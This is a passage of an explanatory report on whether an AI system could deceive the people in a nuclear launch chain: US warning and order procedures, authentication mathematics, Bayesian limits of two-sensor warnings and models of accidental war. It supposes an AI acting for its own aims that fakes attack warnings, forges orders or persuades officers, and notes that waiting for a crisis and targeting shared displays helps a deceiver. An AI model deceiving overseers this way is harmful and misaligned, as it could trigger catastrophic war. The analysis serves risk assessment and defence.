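# Could an AI deceive the people in a nuclear launch chain? False warnings, forged orders and persuasion

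## The people and checks between a warning and a nuclear launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, links and rules a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order to its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports that the American version has, by some estimates, 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Machines do most of the sensing and carry the messages, while people judge whether a warning is real, brief the president, choose a response, check the order and turn the keys.

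Several governments have promised that humans, and never an AI, will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired general Jack Shanahan argues that this agreement overshadows a harder problem: the quality of the information that reaches those humans. An AI system with no access to a weapon or a launch computer could still try to deceive the people who do have access. It could show warning officers an attack that is not happening, send crews an order that no president gave, or talk somebody in the chain into a step they would otherwise refuse. Nobody has publicly reported an attempt, so any assessment of what an AI could achieve this way has to start from what each person in the chain checks and how long they have to check it.

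### From the satellites to the president

Infrared satellites detect the exhaust of a large rocket almost as soon as it ignites. Ground stations pass the data to the US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), to US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs this sequence for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, partly from interviews with former officials. Small teams at NORAD and Strategic Command make a first estimate of how confident they are that an attack is under way. They have to assess at least one civilian or military launch every day, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), by a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of US alert policy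 (National Security Archive, 2019). If the teams report "medium or high confidence", officers alert the White House, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023).

Five ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, later track the missiles in mid-flight and estimate where they will land. Their range is about 3,000 miles, so they would detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. They provide the second kind of sensor needed for dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles should both show an attack. A fault or trick that affects a heat sensor ought not to affect a radar.

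Public accounts disagree about how binding this rule is. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In Knight-Boyle's sequence, the teams send up a first assessment based on the data they have, and a president could order a launch before any radar report arrived. Blair writes that Strategic Command tries to get a head start and may begin the procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, or even before a missile has left the ground. The accounts may be using "alert" for different moments. But on the looser reading, dual phenomenology governs how much confidence officers should place in a warning, and nothing in the public descriptions indicates that it would stop a president from acting on one sensor.

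A conference call links the warning teams to the president. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers on the call normally compare the warning with other intelligence, then bring in more senior people, and add the president if necessary. If the sensors showed a massive surprise attack, the Strategic Command chief or the duty officer at the Pentagon centre would probably bring the president in immediately. Blair reports that in the decade before 2018, such conferences were triggered by exercises and by missile launches and launch preparations by North Korea and others. Key advisers often didn't get the notice in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

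### One person decides

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and no one else has to agree. The National Security Council adopted this principle of sole authority in 1948, and the Defense Department restated it in 2024. Officers and ministers can advise, question and object. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command", according to a Congressional Research Service briefing on launch authority. The defence secretary does not confirm the order, contrary to what many people believe. Military law requires officers to refuse an illegal order, but according to the same briefing, doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

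The hurry comes from launch on warning, which means launching in response to detected missiles before they arrive. American writers often call it "launch under attack". Falcone and colleagues trace the posture to 1979 and the fear that a Soviet first strike would destroy both the silo missiles and the means of commanding them. Its defenders, whose case the Council on Foreign Relations summarises, point out that a president doesn't have to use the option and that enough US forces would survive to retaliate afterwards. Critics reply that the option still shapes the decision. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, another former head of the strategic forces, describing a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

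If presidents feel free to wait, a false warning will mostly be exposed after half an hour, when no warheads have landed. But if the drill pushes them to respond quickly, the warning has to convince people for only a few minutes. Blair, who sides with Butler, describes the whole chain's reaction as close to a rehearsed script in which everyone expects the president to authorise a response. Kehler and other former officials describe more deliberation, but also a procedure built around speed. No real attack has tested either account.

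### The order and the checks on it

A president who has chosen an option must first prove his or her identity with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". The president carries the card or leaves it in the briefcase that a military aide keeps close by. The command centre asks the president for the code and compares the answer with its own copy. The card does not unlock anything, although people often call it "the nuclear codes".

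The centre then puts the decision into an emergency action message, the coded form of a US nuclear order, and sends it directly to the crews. The message specifies the war plan and the start time, and includes the codes that release the weapons and the codes crews use to check where the message came from.

For that last check the crews use sealed authenticators, cards that they keep in a locked safe and open when an order arrives. If the codes agree, the order is valid and they proceed. Authentication is a check that a message or a speaker is what it claims to be. The Pentagon centre and its alternates hold every code in the message, so a match shows only that the order came from somebody with a command centre's codes. Only the command centre has checked the president's identity, and Blair writes that the crews assume the president stands behind the order.

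Two further safeguards limit what any one person can do. The first is the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to act together on a critical step, with the president as the sole exception. Two officers in each silo crew turn their keys simultaneously, and a submarine launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. The second safeguard is the coded lock. The best-known type, the permissive action link, keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code, which the crews do not have in advance. Blair dates the locks to 1970 for bombers, 1977 for silo missiles and 1997 for submarines. According to an article in War on the Rocks, when a president picks a limited option, the crews receive unlock codes only for the missiles in that option. So a crew that fully believed a forged order still could not carry it out unless the forger had supplied working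 codes.

The silo force also has a voting system. Five crews of two officers share a squadron of fifty missiles, and two crews' votes are enough to launch them all, so four of the five crews would have to hold back to prevent a launch. The designers were evidently at least as worried that crews might fail to act on a valid order as that they might act on a false one.

### The minutes at each step

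A missile from Russia needs about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might need half that. Lewis, an arms control scholar, subtracts the time crews need to launch and gets a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. Estimates of the president's own share vary more. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, gives the lowest figure, probably because its timeline allows more of the half hour for establishing that an attack is happening. Congress ordered a study of ways to lengthen the decision time, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried it out.

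| Step | Time | Who can slow or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment by the warning teams | 3 minutes from the first sensor reports, per Blair | The teams, if they report low confidence |
| Radar confirmation | About 10 minutes after launch, per Knight-Boyle | The teams, if radar shows nothing |
| Briefing on options | As little as 30 seconds, per Blair | Advisers, by argument alone |
| President's decision | Under 10 minutes, per the Congressional Research Service; 6 or less, per Blair; 2 to 3 at best, per the Nuclear Threat Initiative | The president |
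| Identification and sending of the order | About 1 minute, per Knight-Boyle; a couple, per Blair | The command centre, if the code is wrong or the order illegal |
| Silo crews | 2 minutes, per Lewis; 2 to 7, per War on the Rocks | Four of the five crews in a squadron |
| Submarine crews | 12 minutes, per Lewis; 15 to 20, per War on the Rocks | The officers whose participation a launch requires |

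The steps overlap, so the column does not add up to a total. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch. Senior commanders see the order at the same time as the crews, and Blair thinks Strategic Command would almost certainly be too late if it tried to cancel launches from silos and submarines. In practice, the last people with both the standing and the opportunity to object are those on the conference call and in the Pentagon centre.

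These times apply when a warning starts the process. The political scientist Peter Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military, and in the second there is no deadline. In that case, Kehler told Knight-Boyle, his first call as commander would have been to his own operations centre, to ask why the president was talking about nuclear weapons at all. He thought the officer who received such an order should ask for more information before acting on it. Blair writes that submarines would surface to confirm an order that came with no prior rise in alert. These checks make it harder for a deceiver to start a launch when there has been no warning. A false warning creates a deadline, which leaves less time for the questions that might expose it.

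### Where deception could enter

False data would enter at the front of the chain, among the warning teams and the leaders they brief. Falcone and colleagues call the injection of false data into computer systems "spoofing", and distinguish hiding real missiles from inventing missiles that do not exist. Only the second could provoke a launch against a country that had attacked nobody. If that deception worked, the resulting order would be genuine. The president would give the right code, the command centre would send a proper message, the crews would find a match, and every safeguard after the decision would work as designed. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, an article about presidential power rather than deception, finds procedures to verify that officers carry out the president's order correctly, but few to certify that the attack is justified.

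Forged orders would target the crews, who face the densest set of checks in the chain. A forger would need current authentication and unlock codes, and getting them would take an intrusion or a disloyal insider. The forger might instead impersonate the president to the command centre. A voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, might sound right, but the officer there also needs the code from the card. Blair warned in 2018 that cyber intrusions could generate both a deceptive presidential command and its authentication. In the 2025 defence act, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the "validation of communication from command authorities".

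Persuasion could target people at different points in the chain, including a warning officer who is unsure how to rate an ambiguous track, an adviser, a president, or a technician who is pressured into breaking a security rule (known in computer security as social engineering). Shanahan expects adversaries to fabricate audio or video of leaders making crisis statements and to use language models for disinformation that distorts the indicators on which warning depends, or even internal military communications. This could begin weeks before any missile appeared on a screen. Knight-Boyle notes that the warning teams are more likely to involve the president if other intelligence supports the threat, and especially if the country is already in a crisis with the supposed attacker. A false warning would therefore be easier to believe if someone had first made the crisis look worse. The two-person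 rule helps against the persuasion of a single officer, but it does not apply to the president.

The officer who receives a false message runs the same check whoever sent it. The sender's identity matters more for motive. Falcone and colleagues think that a major nuclear rival would benefit more from hiding its own missiles, while a weaker state or a terrorist group would be more likely to fake missiles that don't exist, hoping to start a war between others. An AI system pursuing its own aims, with no government behind it, would be more like the terrorist group because it too would be outside the nuclear exchange, although the data centres it ran on might be caught in it. A state or group that uses AI as a tool has territory or members to lose if somebody traces the deception back to it. It is hard to say whether anything similar would restrain an AI acting for itself.

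A warning system can also malfunction without anyone deceiving it. Falcone and colleagues worry that a machine-learning model trained too heavily on Russian and Chinese missiles could misread a new North Korean one. The operator would see the same wrong answer on the screen in either case, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, makes both kinds of error harder to catch. But a deceiver has every reason to make false signals appear on two different sensors during the worst week of a crisis, while malfunctions would usually line up that way only by coincidence. A good record against malfunctions is therefore only weak evidence of safety against deliberate deception.

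Experts disagree about how much AI now sits between the sensors and the operators. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration had begun in the United States. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be throughout NC3 but should be kept out of the decision to use the weapons. The extent of integration matters because an operator who sees only a program's conclusion has fewer ways to catch false data than one who can inspect the raw sensor output.

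### Other nuclear states

Russia's system is the most similar to the American one, as both are large, ageing networks under a single decision-maker, but it grew out of a stricter tradition. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave some commanders advance authority to launch under certain conditions. Soviet leaders, as Blair (2014) describes, refused to do so and relied on deep bunkers and a "dead hand" apparatus, now usually called Perimeter, that automated retaliation. An automated system has fewer people to deceive, but also fewer who might doubt a false warning. Soviet leaders also copied launch on warning from the United States, so a false warning of an attack would put the same kind of pressure on leaders in Moscow.

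Saltini and colleagues write that China can adopt new technology quickly because its network is simpler and has little Cold War hardware to replace. This could give China better sensors. Knight-Boyle points out that the old American systems were largely safe from cyberattack because they had no connection to the internet, and that their modern replacements will be less safe. If the same is true of China, new technology could also leave its network more exposed to falsified data.

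India and Pakistan both place the decision with a committee under the prime minister. India has a Political Council supported by an Executive Council, and Pakistan has a National Command Authority whose Strategic Plans Division runs nuclear matters day to day. A deceiver would in principle have to convince several people. But the two countries share a border, and a missile between them would arrive in a fraction of the half hour American planners work with, so a committee might have very little time to disagree. Saltini and colleagues add that both states keep their command posts close to the political centre with less infrastructure behind them, which raises the worry that a single failure, or presumably a single successful deception, could affect the whole system.

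In Britain the prime minister alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and in France the president does. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France divides its own between submarines and aircraft. Neither has silo missiles that it must fire quickly or risk losing, so the main American argument for launching on warning does not apply to them. A false attack warning would put less pressure to launch on British or French leaders than on an American president, but forged orders and persuasion would not obviously be less dangerous in those countries.

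Every nuclear state keeps much of this secret. Saltini and colleagues say that large parts of US NC3 are classified and that they had to infer some of what they describe. Specialists disagree even about what is in the president's briefcase. Knight-Boyle lists secure communications equipment, while Blair says there is none. Some people with experience of the system say that a president's first notice could be an ordinary call to a mobile phone, but Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, insist that there is a formal procedure. An outsider can work out fairly well what a code comparison or a second sensor can prove. It is much harder to learn how reliably tired people carry out those checks, and governments rarely publish the results of the exercises that would show it.

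## Theory: what a code or a sensor reading can prove

Mathematicians have worked out exact limits on how well a forger can do against a code. No equally exact limits exist for attack warnings, because an incoming missile carries no shared secret that the officer at the screen could check. The officer can only estimate the likelihood of an attack from the sensor data. That estimate can depend far more on the chance that somebody has tampered with the data than on the quality of the sensors.

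### How often a forger can guess right

*Codes Which Detect Deception* (1974), by Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, started authentication theory with the example of a casino owner whose manager reports less than the slot machines took and keeps the difference. The owner fits each machine with an encoder and a generator of secret keys, and keeps a duplicate of the generator. Each machine encrypts the amount it took that day with a key that the manager doesn't have. To keep cheating, the manager has to invent a message that the owner will accept.

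According to the textbook *Cryptography*, much of the later theory came from Gustavus Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Simmons (1985), in *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, describes a sender who reports an observation to a distant receiver over a channel that an opponent controls. The opponent knows everything about the system except the key in use, and can cheat in two ways. Impersonation means sending a message when the real sender has sent none. Substitution means intercepting a genuine message and replacing it with a different one. In a launch chain, impersonation would mean sending a forged order when no real one had been sent, and substitution would mean replacing a real order with one that, for example, named a different target.

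A key has to guard against both, and the two jobs compete. Impersonation is hard if each message is valid under only a few of the possible keys, because a forger who picks a message blindly will probably pick a bad one. But a genuine message then gives a lot away, since anyone who sees it can rule out all the keys under which it would be invalid. Johansson, in *Authentication codes*, needs only a few lines of algebra for this. Let I be the information about the key, in bits, that a message gives away, and let H be the uncertainty about the key that remains afterwards. Then:

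- P(impersonation succeeds) ≥ 2^(−I)
- P(substitution succeeds) ≥ 2^(−H)

I and H add up to the whole uncertainty about the key, which is at most log₂ K bits for K possible keys. Multiplying the two lines therefore shows that the product of the two probabilities is at least 1/K, so a forger who chooses the better attack always has at least a 1/√K chance of success. With 2^40 keys, about a trillion, that minimum is about one success in a million attempts.

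Designers can reach this limit with simple arithmetic. The sender and receiver share a key made of two secret numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 100, and each possible order has its own number, s, in the same range. The sender attaches a tag, the remainder when a + s × b is divided by 101. A forger who has seen nothing has one chance in 101 of guessing the tag. Seeing one genuine order and its tag gives the forger one equation with two unknowns. That leaves 101 possible keys, each of which gives a different tag for any other order, so the chance is still one in 101. There are 101² = 10,201 possible keys in total, and one in 101 is the lowest chance the limit allows for that many. But if the sender uses the same key for a second, different order, the forger can solve for both secret numbers.

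If a code is badly chosen, one genuine message can be enough for a forger to break it. Simmons gives a small example with four keys and four possible messages, in which a forger who has seen no genuine message succeeds half the time. In one version, a forger who sees a genuine message and knows what it meant can work out the key and succeed every time. This is the reason for using a code once and then destroying it.

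A code on a card in a safe can be simpler still. Suppose the sender and receiver both hold the same four random letters under seal and use them only once. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, so a single guess succeeds about twice in a million. A thousand guesses would raise the chance to about 0.2%, but by then the receiver would have seen a long run of failures. These odds cover impersonation only. If the letters accompany the order but don't depend on its content, someone who intercepts the message can keep the letters, change the rest and succeed every time. A cleverer use of the same four letters could protect against both attacks, but the square-root limit means it could reduce both risks to one in 676 at best. Getting both down to one in 456,976 takes eight letters.

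None of these limits depends on the forger's skill. An AI that has to guess four random letters will do no better than a person guessing at random. The methods in everyday use give a weaker guarantee. Johansson points out that message authentication codes, the standard way of checking messages with a shared key, are not secure against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that digital signatures depend on problems such as factoring large numbers being hard. An AI that found a much faster way to solve those problems could weaken the signatures, but not a random one-time code.

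### Stolen keys and deceived senders

All of this assumes that the forger has to guess. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the forger has stolen the four-letter code. The forger's overall chance of success is then about 1.02 in 10,000, almost all of it from theft. Lengthening the code to eight letters would lower that only to about 1.00 in 10,000, and no code length would lower it below the chance of theft.

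*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same kind of floor on the chance of error in ordinary computers. Many security systems use a test for prime numbers that wrongly accepts a number that isn't prime at most a quarter of the time, so programmers repeat it until the chance of error is about 2^(−128). But a stray cosmic ray can flip one bit in the computer's memory and make the test accept every number. The paper estimated the chance of this over a month at around 3 in 10 trillion, which is more than 2^80 times the chance of error the programmers thought they had reached. Repeating the test doesn't reduce this risk, but better memory hardware does. The equivalent for a launch code is better custody of the cards and closer vetting of the people who handle them.

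Anyone who holds the key can produce a message that passes every test, so an insider doesn't need to steal anything. Simmons assumes that sender and receiver trust each other completely and that neither works with the opponent, though he calls this assumption unrealistic in general, especially in business. The mathematics offers no protection against a dishonest insider, so the two-person rule and the separate unlock codes have to provide it.

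Simmons also leaves out an opponent who can influence what the sender observes. He says the model could easily be extended to cover this, but treats it as beyond the scope of his paper. For a nuclear order, it is the central case. If a president who wrongly believes an attack is under way sends a valid order, the authentication system has nothing to detect, whether it has ten keys or a trillion. Another of Simmons's papers, *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, lists two aims of authentication, neither of which is to check whether the originator was right: to confirm who originated a message, and to confirm that nobody has altered, repeated or delayed it.

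Stronger codes therefore make forging an order less attractive relative to falsifying a warning. A deceiver would have good reason to mislead the person entitled to use a one-time code rather than try to guess it.

### What two alarms are worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Applied to warnings, it compares how often alarms come from real attacks with how often they come from anything else. The following numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret or unknown. The chance of a missile attack in any hour is one in 10 million, or about one attack in 1,100 years. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm a year.

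In 10 billion such hours, there would be an attack in 1,000, and a single sensor would detect 990 of them. The same sensor would give a false alarm in about 1.14 million of the other hours. So when the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is 990 in about 1.14 million, or 0.09%. An officer with only this alarm to go on would be right to assume a fault.

A second sensor that works on a different principle makes it much easier to tell an attack from a false alarm. Both sensors would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but independent false alarms would coincide in the same hour only about 130 times. Two alarms together therefore mean an 88% chance of an attack. If the second sensor stays silent, the chance falls to about one in 115,000. The case for dual phenomenology rests entirely on this difference, and it is very strong when errors are accidental.

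If there is also a one-in-a-million chance each hour that somebody fakes an alarm on both sensors, that adds 10,000 hours with two false alarms. Real attacks then account for 980 of the 11,110 hours with two alarms, so the chance that two alarms mean an attack falls from 88% to about 9%.

More accurate sensors would hardly help against this deceiver. If engineers cut each sensor's false alarm rate by 90%, the probability that two alarms meant an attack would rise only from 8.8% to 8.9%, compared with 99.9% if there were no deceiver. Adding a source of evidence that the deceiver couldn't falsify would help much more. With a third sensor of this kind, three alarms together would bring the probability back above 99%. If the deceiver could falsify all three sensors, the third would add almost nothing.

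One in a million per hour amounts to one successful deception in about 114 years. That may be far too high, since nobody has publicly reported even one attempt. If successful deception were a hundred times rarer, the probability of an attack after two alarms would be 81%, and the officers' faith in the second sensor would be largely justified. The result depends on whether a double falsification is more or less likely than a real attack. Because attacks are extremely unlikely in a normal hour, even rare deceptions can outnumber them.

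In a crisis both become likelier. The table shows how the same two alarms should count under different assumptions.

| Situation | Chance of attack per hour | Chance of double falsification per hour | Chance that two alarms mean an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times, no deceiver | 1 in 10 million | None | 88% |
| Normal times, possible deceiver | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 9% |
| Crisis, no deceiver | 1 in 100,000 | None | 99.9% |
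| Crisis, attack and deception both 100 times likelier | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Crisis, attack 1,000 times likelier, deception 10 times | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, attack 100 times likelier, deception 1,000 times | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

The difference between the third and fourth rows is the worrying one. Looking at the same screens, officers who never consider deception would be almost certain of an attack, while officers who allow for it would put the chance at 9%. An actual crisis could resemble any of the last four rows, and the people on the conference call would have no good way to tell which. A deceiver who waits for a crisis pushes the numbers towards the last row, just when officers are most inclined to think the third applies.

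Even a 9% chance of attack is almost 900,000 times the chance in an ordinary hour, and a president might feel unable to ignore it. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, Marsh (1985) points out that any change to the rule for responding to warnings that lowers the chance of failing to respond to a real attack also raises the chance of responding to a false warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the same trade-off for an intelligence analyst who must either alert a leader or wait for more evidence. The analyst's choice depends partly on how much time the leader would need to respond.

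War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that launch on warning is a bad trade-off. The United States will retaliate against a real attack anyway, so the option to launch early makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. This assumes that enough weapons, and enough of the people who command them, would survive to retaliate later. If so, a president could treat a 9%, or even an 88%, chance that the attack is real as a reason to wait half an hour.

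*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), however, quotes Blair's account of how NORAD weighed evidence of a Soviet attack. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the general picture of whether an enemy was preparing for war. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a bad enough crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so one alarm from satellites or radars was enough. In the invented example, a single alarm when attack is 100 times likelier than usual means only an 8% chance that the attack is real, and at 1,000 times likelier the chance is 46%. Neither figure accounts for deliberate deception. Under the rule Blair describes, a deceiver who had also helped to create the sense of crisis would need to falsify only one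 sensor.

Blair adds that in a crisis NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. This was a sensible precaution against an enemy trying to hide real missiles, but it meant that some ordinary breakdowns would count as evidence of an attack that wasn't happening.

### Several people with the same screen

People can also provide independent evidence. Suppose a false message has to get past three people, each of whom catches 90% of fakes. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that a fake gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If they all rely on the same screen, whatever fools one will fool the others, so the probability is 1 in 10 however many people check it.

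Most real arrangements fall between full independence and full dependence on a shared source, usually closer to dependence than people would guess. If the three work independently nine times out of ten and all depend on one screen the tenth time, a fake gets through about once in 90 attempts, which is about eleven times as often as if they always worked independently.

Separate screens are not enough either, because fakes vary in quality. Suppose nine fakes in ten are crude enough for everyone to spot, and the tenth is good enough to fool everyone. Each person tested alone would catch 90%. Together they would still miss the same one in ten, and a competent deceiver would send only the good ones. Officers' high individual scores in an exercise therefore show little about how the group would do against an opponent who prepares carefully and tries once.

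Gunn and colleagues show how a rare shared fault can undermine the evidence of even a large number of witnesses. In their example of a police line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90% of witnesses will pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. With no other evidence either way, the probability of guilt rises with the first three unanimous witnesses, then begins to fall, and never reaches 95% however many agree. When ten witnesses all choose the same man, their agreement is a sign that something is wrong with the line-up. Gunn and colleagues note that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had condemned, and their model suggests that this rule had a sound statistical basis.

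The comparison between witnesses and missile sensors is imperfect. Witnesses are unreliable, so perfect agreement among many of them is surprising even when the suspect is guilty. Good sensors should agree about a real attack, so their agreement alone shouldn't make an officer suspicious. In both cases, though, if the sources might share a fault, there is a limit to how much their agreement can raise confidence.

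The two-person rule was meant to protect against one officer being disloyal, disturbed or careless. Both officers compare the same message with the same card, so if a false message carries the right code, the second officer will probably reach the same conclusion as the first. Sensors can have a similar problem. A satellite and a radar are physically independent, but in Marsh's description of the American system in 1985, both send their data through processing stations and communication links to the same command posts. They are independent only until the data come together. Officers who can question a radar site directly, by a separate route, have more independent evidence than officers who see two symbols on one display.

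### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the risk that a false alarm leads to war. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used alarm figures released by NORAD and a mathematical model of the steps from warning to launch. They concluded that if both superpowers adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

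Marsh had already criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey. They had counted every conference NORAD called to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm, though NORAD did not define the term that way. They also assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm took too long to resolve, which left out the people who might refuse. Marsh thought the rising number of conferences had innocent explanations, including more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the criteria for calling one. In Marsh's own model, accidental war was not very probable under "launch under attack" but significantly more likely under "launch on warning". This literature distinguishes the two terms, with Barrett and colleagues defining the first as waiting for both satellite and radar evidence and the second as acting on either.

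Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed public model, a fault tree, which is a diagram that links an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the main branch, sensors falsely indicate an attack, the warning officers take it seriously enough to bring in the president (or the Russian equivalent), and the leader decides to launch. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year to look at possible threats, and either none or two a year at the next level, which normally required confirmation from a second sensor. The model treats such events as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur randomly at a steady average rate. It then multiplies that rate by the chance that each further safeguard fails.

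Barrett and colleagues' mean estimate of the annual probability of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia is 0.02, which would add up to about 18% over a decade. The median is 0.009, and the 90% range runs from 0.0002 to 0.07, a factor of 350. The range is so wide largely because nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch on a serious false warning. They found only one case outside a crisis, in which the leader did not launch, and none during a crisis. For crises, they therefore let the probability take any value between 0 and 1.

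Two other estimates look similar to that of Barrett and colleagues, but they cover more than war by mistake. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the expected probability of nuclear war by any of three routes over the previous 66 years at more than 50%, equivalent to about 1% a year. Martin Hellman also arrived at about 1% a year for the failure of deterrence from all causes. Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman, so their agreement with him is only partly independent.

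In all these models, errors happen by accident. Barrett and colleagues explicitly treat the timing of false indications as random, and they assume that terrorists do not choose a moment of crisis for their attack. The assumption matters because, on their figures, crises account for about half the estimated risk, even though the United States and Russia spend an average of only about half a day a year in a crisis like that of 1962. A random fault is very unlikely to fall in that half-day, but a deceiver can wait for a crisis before acting.

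The model includes one kind of deliberate act, a nuclear attack by terrorists that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. Barrett and colleagues estimate that this would produce a top-level false warning 0.0006 times a year, compared with 0.01 for ordinary false alarms. If leaders would believe such a warning only during a crisis, the terrorist figure drops to 0.0000008. This drop of about 750-fold is close to the ratio of a whole year to that half-day, so it seems to come mostly from assuming that terrorists strike at random times. A group that waited for a crisis would remove most of the reduction. Barrett and colleagues concede that they may have neglected the behaviour of intelligent adversaries and that the true probability could be higher.

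A second assumption in the model is that officers take a random time to resolve each false alarm, a few minutes on average. If the average is 3.5 minutes, the middle of the range that Barrett and colleagues use, 42% of alarms would remain unresolved after three minutes and about 1.4% after 15. This is why the model favours keeping missile submarines far from the other side's coast. If both countries did so, and each believed the other, the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003, because officers would have more time to find the fault. More time would also help against deception, but we can't tell from these figures how much. Past alarms cleared up quickly because nobody was trying to keep them going, whereas a deceiver would want to keep a false alarm going until the leader had decided.

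Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, supports using this kind of analysis for nuclear war but warns that experience from nuclear power and spaceflight is hard to transfer. Deception adds to the difficulty, so the published figures are poor estimates of the total risk if a capable deceiver exists. They aren't a firm minimum either, because Barrett and colleagues think they probably overestimated some inputs, including how often crises occur. RAND, a research organisation, has reported that the US government does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent war, even when deception is left out.

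The absence of any publicly known deception is only weak evidence that deception is rare. Barrett and colleagues tested their model against the fact that no such war had occurred in 37 years. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only an annual probability above about 8%. By the same calculation, even if we knew that nobody had deliberately staged a false attack in 37 years, the rate could still be as high as 8% a year. That is about nine times the one-in-a-million hourly chance that cut the value of two alarms from 88% to 9%.

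## Case record: false attack warnings and falsified instruments

Every publicly known false warning of nuclear attack was an accident. The causes included a radar echo from the moon, sunlight on clouds, a faulty chip and a simulated attack shown on the wrong screen. These cases show how well people cope with accidental errors and which evidence changed their minds. Evidence about deliberate fakes has to come from other fields, mainly industrial sabotage and navigation, where people have successfully falsified instrument readings.

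### Early radar alarms

In October 1960 a new American warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. Officers soon realised it was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on false warnings. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, and in a popular version of the story the officers reasoned that he was unlikely to attack the country he was visiting. The Archive's one-sentence summary doesn't include this reasoning or how long the alarm lasted.

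Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, told him in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that there had been seven false alarms since the first of these radars started work in 1960. NORAD's commander had recorded "no" confidence in all seven. The count must have left out many smaller events. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, found that in 1979 alone officers held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America and another 1,544 about other events, such as natural infrared signals that resembled a rocket. Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 went up to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. None reached the missile attack conference, which includes the president.

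One of the four came at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. A radar on the west coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Later that day, Odom described the incident to his boss, Brzezinski, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The rules technically required the Pentagon duty officer to bring in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the country's most senior general. The officer considered it, but no second radar had confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as part of an old rocket about to fall out of orbit.

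The duty officer was right to hold back, but part of the evidence for this came from waiting until the missile should have landed. Odom added that he could have reached the president by phone instantly, but with only uncertain data to give him. He also said that a different radar had reported a falling space object with high confidence a few weeks earlier. The officers evidently could not learn much from the radar's confidence rating about whether an attack was real.

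A second sensor confirming a launch would not always have helped, because officers also had to work out where the missile was going. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. The sensors correctly detected the launches, but *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

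### The simulated attack of November 1979

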